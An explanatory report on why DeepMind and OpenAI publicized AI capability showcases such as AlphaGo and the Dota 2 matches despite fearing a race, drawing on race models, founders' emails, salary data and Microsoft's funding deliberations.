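# Why AI labs publicized capability showcases despite concerns about racing

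## What the labs showed, and what they feared about a race

Between 2013 and 2022, two companies, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, gave a series of public demonstrations of what their artificial intelligence systems could do. Both had set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Their leaders also said, mostly in private but occasionally in public, that they feared a race in which each developer moves faster and takes less care over safety because it fears that others will reach AGI first. Although this fear gave the labs an obvious reason to keep quiet about their progress, they publicized it.

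In 2017 and early 2018, OpenAI showed off its AI in public while its founders worried about a race. On August 11, 2017, an OpenAI program beat a leading professional at the video game Dota 2, on stage at the game's world championship. The next day Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, wrote on Twitter that people who were not concerned about AI safety should be. On September 4 he added that competition between countries for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3", in posts that Fortune (2023) later reprinted. The following January Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, emailed Musk a plan for the next three years, which OpenAI (2024) published along with other founders' emails. Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he gave the software team three jobs: algorithm development, "public demonstrations", and safety. OpenAI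 chose these emails to answer a lawsuit by Musk, so the selection probably makes the company look good, but the founders wrote them at the time and not for publication.

### What counts as a showcase

A *capability showcase* is a public event or announcement that a lab arranges to show outsiders what an AI system can do. The lab's main aim is to have people watch, so it picks a task that laypeople can follow or a result that will impress them, chooses the timing, and makes sure the press knows. An ordinary paper can report the same ability, but researchers write papers so that other researchers can check the method and build on it. A benchmark score compares a system with others on a standard test, and few people outside the field look at it. A company launches a product to get people to use it, and usually to pay for it.

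| Date | Lab | Showcase | What outsiders saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | DeepMind | Atari | One learning program plays seven old video games from the screen image |
| March 2016, May 2017 | DeepMind | AlphaGo | A program beats the Go champions Lee Sedol, in Seoul, and Ke Jie, in Wuzhen |
| August 2017 to April 2019 | OpenAI | Dota 2 | Programs play professionals, first one against one, later five against five |
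| January 2019 | DeepMind | AlphaStar | A program beats two professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | OpenAI publishes samples of machine-written text and holds back the full model |
| October 2019 | OpenAI | Rubik's Cube hand | A robot hand solves the puzzle one-handed |
| May and June 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | OpenAI describes a far larger language model, then lets selected users try it |
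| November 2020 | DeepMind | AlphaFold 2 | A program comes first by a wide margin in CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures |

Some of these only partly fit the definition. The Atari result began as a research paper and worked as a showcase mainly through recordings of the program at play. GPT-3 became a commercial service within weeks. Independent scientists run CASP, so DeepMind could choose whether to enter and how to announce the result, but not the questions. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 are probably the DeepMind results the public remembers best, and they are the two mentioned in the biographical note on co-founder Demis Hassabis that opens Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026).

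### The two labs and their backers

Hassabis, a chess prodigy who became a game designer and then a neuroscientist, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In a conversation reported by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that the business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Investors were confused. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese commentary that draws on Hassabis's biography, lists the early investments. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel paid $2.3 million for nearly half of the company, and Musk invested $5 million. A $25 million round followed in 2013, with more than half coming from a representative of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing.

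By then Hassabis had tired of proving DeepMind's worth to one investor after another. In 2014 he sold it to Google, for $600 million according to IMD's *Inside the rebel mind of Google's AI pioneer* (2021) or $650 million according to Huxiu. The sale gave DeepMind access to Google's compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Hassabis remained in charge throughout the years of the showcases. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive and became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

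OpenAI had no such parent. Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, announced it as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015. Brockman came from the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, came from Google. In *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, Lashinsky (2015) named Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as funders. Vanian (2016) reported in *Elon Musk's Artificial Intelligence Project Just Got a Free Supercomputer* that the chip maker Nvidia gave OpenAI a supercomputer the next summer.

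OpenAI's founders had rivals in mind even when planning its founding announcement. When Brockman shared a draft in November 2015, Musk objected that $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and told him to announce a $1 billion commitment. Musk left in February 2018. A year later, OpenAI set up a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and kept the nonprofit in control.

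For most of the period, DeepMind could draw on one of the richest companies in the world, while OpenAI had to keep finding backers. An explanation of the showcases that fits OpenAI may therefore not fit DeepMind well.

### How a race could make AI less safe

Two months before the Atari paper appeared, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled this worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses how much care to take. Taking care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability *minus* care finishes first. After that, only the winner's care matters. The more care the winner took, the likelier the AI is to work as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

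A team that trims its precautions slightly gains a slightly better chance of finishing first, but accepts a slightly higher chance of disaster if it does. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the team would mind a rival's success, which Armstrong and colleagues call *enmity*. At zero enmity, a team does not care who wins and has no reason to cut corners. At the top of the scale, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so a great deal of corner-cutting starts to look sensible. But the other teams make the same calculation and trim their precautions too, so the advantage cancels out and every team ends up in about the same position in the race, with less safety than before.

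More rivals make this worse. A team in a crowded field will probably not win, so its own carelessness will probably never harm it, while a little extra speed helps it as much as ever. The formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 80 percent with five if enmity is at its maximum, dropping every precaution is worth as much as the widest possible gap in capability, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Under otherwise the same assumptions, halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger.

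Once teams can see one another's capabilities, the gap between them affects how careful they are. A team with a long lead can be careful because the runner-up could not catch up even by skipping precautions. As the gap narrows, the leader has to drop precautions to stay ahead. In the two-team example, letting both teams see everyone's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50 to about 67 percent. This result is relevant to showcases because a lab that beats a champion in public gives its rivals a better idea of how capable it is.

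Extra teams can lower the danger, however, if teams know only their own strength and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement. Their model is deliberately simple, with each team picking its level of care only once.

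Evidence from people playing such a game is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between a safe move worth one step and an unsafe move worth a step and a half. A winner who had played unsafe faced a growing chance of a setback. The analysis covered 338 people. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, and players' risk preferences did not predict their choices, so neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. In later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after an opponent had just done so, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. The first pattern was solid, but the second reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The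 risk also fell on the player alone, whereas the labs' founders worried about harm to everyone.

### What the founders said to each other

Hassabis preferred to avoid a race by having a single project. Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* describes his hope of gathering elite scientists in a secluded research center to build safe AGI together. According to Huxiu's commentary, Hassabis pitched DeepMind to Musk in similar terms, as a new Manhattan Project with himself as its Oppenheimer. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so the book's account of this hope is partly the recollection of the man who would have led the project. Despite his preference for a single project, Hassabis declined an offer from OpenAI to create a joint venture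 around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode.

Others did not want the one project to belong to Google. In a message to Musk on May 25, 2015, Altman expressed both a fear about AI and a plan to win the race to build it. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He too suggested a Manhattan Project, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

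The split was personal because the circle was small. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, was a guest at Musk's birthday party that July. Musk and Hoffman also sat on a safety council for DeepMind, which met once, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Page and Hassabis attended. According to Walter Isaacson in Time, Musk decided that the council was worthless, began hosting dinners about countering Google and promoting AI safety, and went on to found OpenAI with Altman. Hassabis was furious. According to Mallaby, he felt that Musk and Hoffman had come as invited guests, listened to DeepMind's plans and used what they heard to set up a competitor.

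Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Hassabis warned Musk that the lab's enthusiasm for giving away AI code was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world, in an email that Internal Tech Emails reproduces in *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026). In February 2016, Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in September 2017 that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who joined years after its founding, said in an interview reported by Windows Central that this fear was why OpenAI was founded.

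Nando de Freitas, who had reported to Hassabis at DeepMind, called most of the emails' claims about the lab "absolute rubbish" in a statement that appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He wrote that the DeepMind staff were simply scientists who had opened their labs to these visitors.

Two worries appear in this correspondence. One is that hurried developers will build something unsafe, which is a reason to slow everyone down. OpenAI included this worry in its 2018 Charter, a public statement of principles. The other is that the wrong people will win, which is a reason to get ahead. OpenAI's founders strongly felt this second worry, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

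They also followed DeepMind's showcases. In December 2018 Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis" and attached a newspaper article about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. OpenAI blacked out the name in its own version of the message, but PC Gamer printed it.

### The competing explanations

There are several possible explanations for why the labs kept staging these showcases despite their concerns about a race. One is that few people could do this research, and a spectacular result was a way to attract them. Another is that AGI looked likely to cost billions of dollars, and backers wanted to see something work. A third is that the labs were pursuing science and prestige. On this view, the games were real tests of general intelligence, and any scientist would want to publish the results. The labs may also have wanted to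 prove that AI would benefit people, especially in biology. Some of those involved have said that they meant to warn governments and the public of what was coming. The least flattering explanation is that the labs wanted publicity and chose conditions that would make their systems look good.

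## The case that showcases were needed to hire researchers

Labs may have needed showcases to hire researchers because few people could build these systems. Most of those people already had good jobs at large companies or universities, and a new lab could not outbid Google for all of them. If researchers chose employers largely by reputation, a result that the whole field noticed would be the cheapest way to recruit them. A lab that feared a race would then have a reason to stage showcases, since without good researchers it could neither get ahead nor have much influence on other labs.

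### A small pool of experts

Every showcase of the period relied on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In early 2014, Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who helped originate the method, estimated in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* that there were about 50 experts in it worldwide, many of them still graduate students. The next year, Altman told Musk that a new lab could attract many of the "top ~50".

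The number of deep-learning experts depends on how strictly one defines an expert. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told Businessweek that his company alone had 70 full-time deep-learning experts, up from four three years earlier, and would have hired more if it could have found them. In remarks reprinted in pbokelly's *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines* (2014), he said a top expert cost about as much as a top quarterback prospect in American football. The pool was probably closer to a few hundred people than to 50, but it was still small.

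Companies hired AI professors and students from universities. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 full or partial departures of AI professors between 2004 and 2018, 149 to join companies and 62 to found startups. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, complained in The Economist's *Million-Dollar Babies* that companies were trying to hire his graduate students before they finished their degrees.

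Pay rose accordingly. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census Bureau earnings data for 42,000 AI researchers in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. The share working in industry grew from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. Over the period, earnings for the top 1 percent in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in 2015 dollars, while top university salaries rose only from $301,000 to $392,000.

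### How a visible result could attract them

A researcher with a job offer cannot see much of what matters about a lab, such as how good the colleagues are or whether the group can finish a large project. Recruiters can praise a weak lab as warmly as a strong one, but they cannot make its program beat a champion, so a win gives candidates evidence that a sales pitch does not. A large demonstration also shows that a lab has compute to offer. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had won over the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton partly by offering to let him run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

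Publicity also gives researchers credit. Academics build their careers on published work, and a company that keeps its results secret asks them to give that up. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tried to measure what publishing is worth to them. He compared the job offers each biologist received, because comparing salaries across firms would be misleading. Firms that let their staff publish may hire better scientists, who would earn more anywhere, and may also profit from staying close to new discoveries and share the gains with their staff. The offers that allowed more science tended to come with lower pay, so these scientists were in effect giving up salary to take part in research.

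*The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would have given up publishing without extra pay, while others wanted a large raise in return. Those with more ability and better training asked for more, which supports the hiring explanation, because the labs wanted the most able people. However, both studies dealt with life scientists and ordinary papers, and a lab can let its staff publish papers without putting on showcases.

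### The Atari games and the sale of DeepMind

DeepMind's first showcase was a program described in a December 2013 paper. It learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, without being given the rules. It used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. A neural network took in the screen image and estimated how many points each joystick move would eventually lead to. The program usually chose the move with the highest estimate, compared the prediction with what happened, and adjusted the network. It became better than an expert human at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but did less well at Q*bert and Space Invaders, where the best strategy is less obvious.

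The next month Google bought the company, and it seems to have paid mainly for the staff. Bengio estimated that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 50 employees were deep-learning experts, and thought they were the main reason for the purchase. Sources told the news site Re/code that the deal was "in large part" a way to acquire talent and that Larry Page had led it himself, according to Reason's *Google To Buy AI Startup* (2014). These early reports put the price at $400 million, lower than later reports did, which is about $33 million per expert if one ignores everything else Google got. Braun (2014), a machine-learning researcher, was startled by a reported price of $500 million but decided it was probably justified because people this skilled were so rare.

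The sale shows how much a team of experts was worth, but DeepMind gathered its dozen experts before it had shown the public anything, which does not fit the hiring explanation. Reason called it secretive, and it had no product. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reports that it had still been hiring people away from Google and Facebook, and dates Facebook's interest in the company to 2012, before the Atari paper. DeepMind's researchers went to conferences and published papers that Bengio considered "fairly high-level", so their peers knew who they were, and that was apparently enough to attract recruits. The Atari result may have helped convince Google that the team was worth buying, but in that case it influenced a backer more than recruits.

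### What OpenAI's founders wrote about hiring

The evidence for OpenAI is more direct, because its founders often wrote to each other about recruiting. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's response to it. As early as June 2015, Altman told Musk that publicly supporting the project would probably help with recruiting, even if Musk had no time to work on it.

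In November, Brockman wrote that OpenAI's launch announcement mainly had to appeal to the researchers it wanted to hire. Musk preferred to aim it at the general public, so that people would root for OpenAI, and to link to a more technical version for recruits. By December 8 he had adopted Brockman's view. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he told Altman, adding that he was not sure Brockman totally got that. Musk's draft of the opening admitted that pay would be low compared with other offers and asked researchers to come for the goal and the structure.

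On December 11, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind would give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day, and that its people were cornering his recruits at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. The Economist described the conference as a place where bosses went to court talent, and put attendance at 3,800, triple the number in 2010. Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. According to Brockman, OpenAI added $100,000 to each salary the day after the launch and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. Altman told Musk that the recruits were in good spirits and thought DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI was trying to keep its recruits with a cause and higher pay before it had demonstrated anything.

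Three weeks later, Hassabis's warning about giving away AI code prompted Sutskever to email the other founders. He described the danger raised in an essay Hassabis had recommended. If AI suddenly became much more capable, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help someone unscrupulous who had a great deal of hardware. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

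This exchange shows that the founders accepted that openness could make AI less safe later, but chose it for now in order to hire. Publicly, they gave a different reason. When a Wired fact checker asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, Brockman answered that this was the best approach in the short term for benefiting the world and did not mention recruiting, though he may have believed both reasons.

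Musk came closest to asking for a showcase on February 19, 2016. He warned that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He wrote that OpenAI therefore had to find the best people in the world and needed a notable result within 6 to 9 months to prove it was serious. The breakthrough could be modest, as long as it caught the attention of "key talent around the world". Sutskever thought the existing staff could produce a "conventionally significant result" in that time, but that a field-changing one would take longer. He agreed that OpenAI needed the best people, and argued that top researchers mattered more than large computing clusters because AI still lacked key ideas.

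Two days later, Brockman sent the founders a list of what OpenAI and its competitors were paying.

| Who | Pay or offer, February 2016 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding team | $275,000 a year, plus stock in Y Combinator companies |
| New OpenAI staff | $175,000 a year, plus a $125,000 bonus or stock |
| John Schulman, offer from DeepMind | $250,000 a year in total |
| Wojciech Zaremba, verbal offer from Facebook | about $1.25 million a year |
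| Andrew Tulloch, at Facebook | $800,000 a year, much of it stock |
| Ian Goodfellow, at Google | $165,000 a year, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Apple's offers | $550,000 a year, probably plus stock |

These figures are the best evidence that a strong reputation could save a lab money on salaries. Tulloch would have had to give up about $500,000 a year to accept OpenAI's standard terms. If a famous result persuaded ten such people to accept those terms, OpenAI would save $5 million a year, almost half of the $11 million it spent in 2016. Schulman and Zaremba had already joined OpenAI despite their other offers. DeepMind, the rival Musk feared most, made the lowest outside offer on the list, perhaps because its reputation helped it recruit. But the people on the list differed in experience, and one offer is weak evidence.

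However, Brockman did not trust reputation to close the gap. He reported that Tulloch was worried about the pay cut, and that Goodfellow was not mainly interested in money but wanted to be able to buy a house. Musk told him to go higher and do whatever it took, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". OpenAI's 2016 tax filing shows that it spent more than $7 million of its $11 million on salaries and benefits, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*. It paid Goodfellow over $800,000 for only part of the year, more than the annual package he had left at Google. Sutskever earned more than $1.9 million, as Gofman and Jin note. Even that may have been a discount, since Brockman argued in 2017 that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by leaving Google. But OpenAI was already paying heavily for the people it most wanted a year before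 its first Dota 2 match.

### What DeepMind paid as it became famous

DeepMind had Google's money from 2014, so it had less need to attract researchers with fame instead of pay. It grew from 70 employees to more than 350 in two and a half years, according to a job listing that Business Insider quoted in 2016. Its spending on staff grew even faster.

| Year | DeepMind's staff and related costs |
|---|---|
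| 2015 | £44 million |
| 2016 | £105 million |
| 2017 | £200 million |
| 2018 | £398 million |
| 2019 | £468 million |
| 2021 | £969 million |
| 2022 | £595 million |

The first two figures come from Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*, the third from Business Insider, and the next two from The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. DeepMind reported the last two in its accounts for 2022. They cover travel, equipment and software as well as pay, so they are only a rough guide to salaries.

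DeepMind's accounts contain no evidence that fame made hiring cheaper. Its costs per person seem to have risen sharply after AlphaGo made it world-famous in 2016. Hassabis gave the headcount as about 700 in 2017, which implies costs of roughly £290,000 per person. DeepMind employed about 1,000 people by the time it filed its 2019 accounts, which puts that year's costs at about £470,000 per person. Its leading scientists could earn more than $1 million a year because Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft wanted them too. Pay was rising throughout the industry, so DeepMind might have had to spend even more without its reputation.

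Competition for researchers has not eased since. In June 2025, Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* reported that the offers to PhDs had raised fears of an academic brain drain. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reported that by July 2026 the companies were also recruiting prominent economists. Alexander Imas had joined Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek had joined Anthropic.

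### Why stage a match when papers and pay also recruit?

The few dozen leading experts could judge a lab by reading its papers and talking to its staff at conferences, so they did not need to watch a program play a game. A paper also costs far less than a staged match and credits researchers by name. Permission to publish did not set DeepMind and OpenAI apart, because large technology companies also promised to let their staff write papers. The Economist noted, however, that these companies kept many profitable findings to themselves.

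It is also unclear how much most AI researchers would give up for public credit. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry then published 65 percent fewer papers a year, the Becker Friedman Institute reports, while their earnings rose 63 percent relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. Stern found the opposite trade among biologists, who accepted lower pay in order to publish. But the averages for AI researchers cover companies of every kind, and those who cared most about publishing may have chosen DeepMind or OpenAI for that reason.

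A match makes more sense as a way to recruit people outside the small circle of experts. On launch day Musk urged OpenAI's staff to look for brilliant people who had not finished graduate school or even college, and to hire them before they made a breakthrough. Such people, and engineers from other fields, might never read a machine-learning paper but could easily hear about a victory over a champion. The labs also needed many of them. OpenAI had about 40 people at the start of 2017, and in January 2018 Brockman planned to expand it to 900 by the end of 2020, far more than the pool of established experts could supply.

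OpenAI also had to rely on demonstrations for its scientific reputation more than an ordinary research group would, because it played down papers. In the same email, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. He listed only two major demonstrations of working systems from the past five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's own Dota program.

But OpenAI had grown to 55 people by July 2017, a month before its Dota program first appeared on stage. They had come for its cause, well-known founders, early openness and salaries. Musk's deadline of 6 to 9 months had passed long before the match. When Brockman explained in January 2018 how he would hire more people, he cited the style of recruiting he had used in OpenAI's early days and did not credit the Dota victory with bringing anyone in.

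Brockman also wrote that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp", meaning pay. If that was true, the candidates who turned OpenAI down already thought well of it, and another victory would not have changed their minds. The Dota match may have helped to build this good opinion, since Brockman also boasted that OpenAI had a reputation for having the most talented team in the field. He also had a motive to blame pay, because he was answering an email in which Musk had said that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure". OpenAI kept staging Dota matches until April 2019. By Brockman's account, it already lacked the money to match its rivals' offers, so the later matches would have helped most with hiring if they persuaded someone to provide that money.

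## The case that showcases raised money: OpenAI's Dota 2 program

OpenAI may have staged its Dota matches to find someone who could pay for computers as well as salaries. By the summer of 2017, its founders thought the hardware for AGI could cost up to $10 billion, about 900 times what OpenAI had spent in 2016. Donors were unlikely to give that much, but investors and the heads of cloud companies might. Most of them could not judge a machine-learning paper, but they could understand a program beating a champion. A lab that feared a race might therefore need showcases to raise money as well as to hire.

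Even DeepMind may have had to compete for compute inside Google. In a July 2017 memo that OpenAI later published, Sutskever estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, from a separate Google lab to build AlphaGo. OpenAI had 600. Sutskever added that the other lab's experiments had apparently used up DeepMind's quotas. He was describing a rival from the outside, so the details about DeepMind may be wrong.

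### How the program learned Dota

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base while seeing only part of the map. Each player controls a hero with its own powers, and a match often lasts 45 minutes. In a much simpler one-on-one version, two heroes fight over a single path. Valve, the game's publisher, ran a world championship called The International every August, and in 2017 the teams played for more than $24 million.

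Like DeepMind's Atari program, OpenAI's used reinforcement learning, but it practiced by playing against a copy of itself, a method called self-play. It started with more or less random moves and earned points for winning and for things that usually help a player win, such as collecting gold. After each batch of games, moves that had turned out better than expected became more likely. The program then played a copy of its improved self, so its opponent was always about as good as it was, which kept the games hard enough to learn from. Sutskever called self-play "magical" because a game with simple rules could produce very complex strategies.

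The program did not need records of human games, so how much it could practice depended mostly on compute. In June 2017, each experiment on the one-on-one game used more than 1,000 processor cores. OpenAI Five, the later program for the full game, used 128,000 cores and 256 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* It played 180 years' worth of Dota a day, about 66,000 times as much as a person playing around the clock.

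### From the choice of game to the world championship

Brockman led the project. The journalist Jon Victor wrote that Brockman "needed a win" in 2017 because he feared being left behind by DeepMind and other bigger rivals. Brockman also worried that OpenAI's researchers would tinker with projects that nobody put into practice, and he hoped Dota would get them working with the engineers. Neither reason was financial, although a lab that had fallen behind would have had trouble finding backers.

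Sutskever told Musk on June 12 that OpenAI would solve the one-on-one game within a month and that fans cared about this version "a fair bit". By July 12, the program had beaten OpenAI's best test player, who ranked in the top 30 in North America. People could still beat it by playing in odd ways it had not learned to handle.

The next day, Brockman met Musk to discuss how to present the result. Afterward he described the meeting to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. Brockman had planned to announce in advance that the program had beaten the best one-on-one player, then let people at The International try it at a terminal. Musk suggested a match against the best player from the winning team, which Brockman preferred. At the same meeting, Musk told him to do whatever was necessary about GPUs and said that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. Musk was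 also going to Sun Valley, an annual gathering of technology and media executives, to ask someone for a donation. The two men were planning the showcase while looking for money, but Brockman did not write in his notes that they expected the match to bring any in.

OpenAI did not wait for a winning team. On August 11, during the tournament, its program played Danil Ishutin, a former world champion known as Dendi, on the main stage. Dendi lost the first game and gave up during the second. That night Musk wrote to the other founders that it was time for OpenAI's next step and that "this is the triggering event." He asked them to meet or talk the next day.

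### The full game and the end of the program

OpenAI then turned to the five-player game. In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two exhibition games against a team of experienced players. It lost a third after viewers on the streaming site Twitch chose a poor combination of heroes for it. Later that month, it lost to two professional teams at The International.

Altman told Musk in December that OpenAI would hold a final tournament in early 2019, open to any professional team, with a large cash prize. He wanted the program to play the unrestricted game. After that, OpenAI would consider its work complete on model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which moves work without learning to predict what the game will do next.

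In the final, held in San Francisco on April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none, though still on a restricted version of the game. OpenAI then let the public play against the program for a few days, and it won more than 99 percent of over 7,000 games. It did not play professionals in public again.

### The talks that followed the first win

The founders had started thinking about investors before Dendi lost. In his July 12 memo, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year, more staff, 5,000 GPUs and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". The GPUs alone would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He wrote that everything on the list except the results would eventually take a lot of capital, and that funding was the biggest thing outside the founders' direct control.

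Sutskever also wrote that funding needs would increase in "lockstep with increased magnitude of results". Taken literally, this means that bigger results would cost more, though it could sound like a plan to use results to attract money. On July 21, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should become a for-profit AI research and hardware company in 2018.

Musk's email after the match seems to have moved this plan forward. According to OpenAI, the "next step" was the for-profit company, and six weeks of negotiations followed. Brockman gave the same account when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He testified that Musk supported a for-profit especially after OpenAI gained attention for its Dota win, Miller (2026) reported in *Musk wanted OpenAI to become a for-profit, OpenAI president tells US court*.

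Brockman was a defendant, and this testimony helped his case. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) explained that OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that Musk sued too late, so the jury's verdict for OpenAI does not settle what his email meant. Still, the timing supports Brockman. Musk had been getting regular reports on the program's progress, so he probably learned little from the match about how good it was. The difference by that evening was that a large audience had seen it win.

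The match did not secure OpenAI's funding at first. Within six weeks of this result, its most famous so far, OpenAI had lost the support of Musk, its main donor. Musk had demanded a majority of the shares, the job of chief executive and initial control of the company. On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever objected that this could give him absolute control over AGI. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. He donated about $38 million in all, according to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), and Brockman's notes from that November record Musk's complaint that he had provided 70 percent of the cash.

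Some of the founders may have wanted money for themselves too. Musk's lawyer showed the jury a journal entry from August 2017 in which Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Brockman testified that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, Local News Matters reported. In their September email to Musk, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Neither document mentions Dota, but people who expected to own part of OpenAI had a personal reason to make it look valuable.

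### Why Microsoft turned down the Dota project

Microsoft is the best test of whether a showcase could win over a funder, because its executives discussed OpenAI's requests at length in private. GeekWire reconstructed the negotiations from more than 200 court documents. The day after OpenAI's launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, noticed that Amazon's cloud business was among the donors and asked his staff whether anyone had approached Microsoft. Amazon was providing OpenAI with $50 million of compute for $10 million. In September 2016, Microsoft offered $60 million for the same price.

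Both cloud companies wanted publicity in return. Altman complained that Amazon had been difficult about marketing commitments. Microsoft hoped OpenAI would lend a "halo effect" to its cloud service, Azure, and drafted terms requiring OpenAI to "evangelize" Microsoft products. Musk told Altman this made him nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the demand. OpenAI obtained this discount almost a year before its first Dota match, when it could offer its founders' names and its researchers' reputations but no famous result.

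By June 2017, Musk was using publicity as a selling point himself. He called Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers for the Dota project, then told his colleagues this would be a major opportunity for Microsoft to promote Azure. His lawyers later stated that Nadella agreed to provide more discounted compute, but Musk wrote in an email at the time only that there was a good chance of this. Microsoft evidently supplied some of the compute behind the win. When Nadella congratulated the founders on August 11, Musk promised to make sure people knew about Microsoft's help.

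Altman tried to build on the win later that month by asking Nadella for a "big partnership" on the five-player game, which would need perhaps $300 million of compute at list prices. OpenAI could pay for only a small part of it. Altman predicted that the result would be the most impressive thing in the history of AI.

Microsoft's internal reaction became public in May 2026, when the court released an email thread that, according to Sherwood News, ran from August 2017 to January 2018. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes it at length. Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive, reported that the company had expected to lose $15 million over three years on the 2016 deal, and that OpenAI would use up its allowance in half that time. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was willing to go ahead if the new deal broke even or lost little enough to count as a marketing expense. He thought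 the "pop" from Altman and Musk would build momentum for Azure.

A few days later, Zander had a loss estimate of about $150 million and called the deal a "non-starter". According to Windows Central, he told Nadella it would make sense only if it directly brought in $500 million or more in extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently. Microsoft therefore placed some value on the publicity, but far less than $150 million.

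Microsoft's publicity and marketing staff also disliked the theme. They took earlier guidance from Nadella to mean that the company did not want "machines beating humans" and would not support any push on it. Zander worried that they were being too literal. Even so, a human champion losing to a machine made Dota easy to understand but harder to sell to Microsoft.

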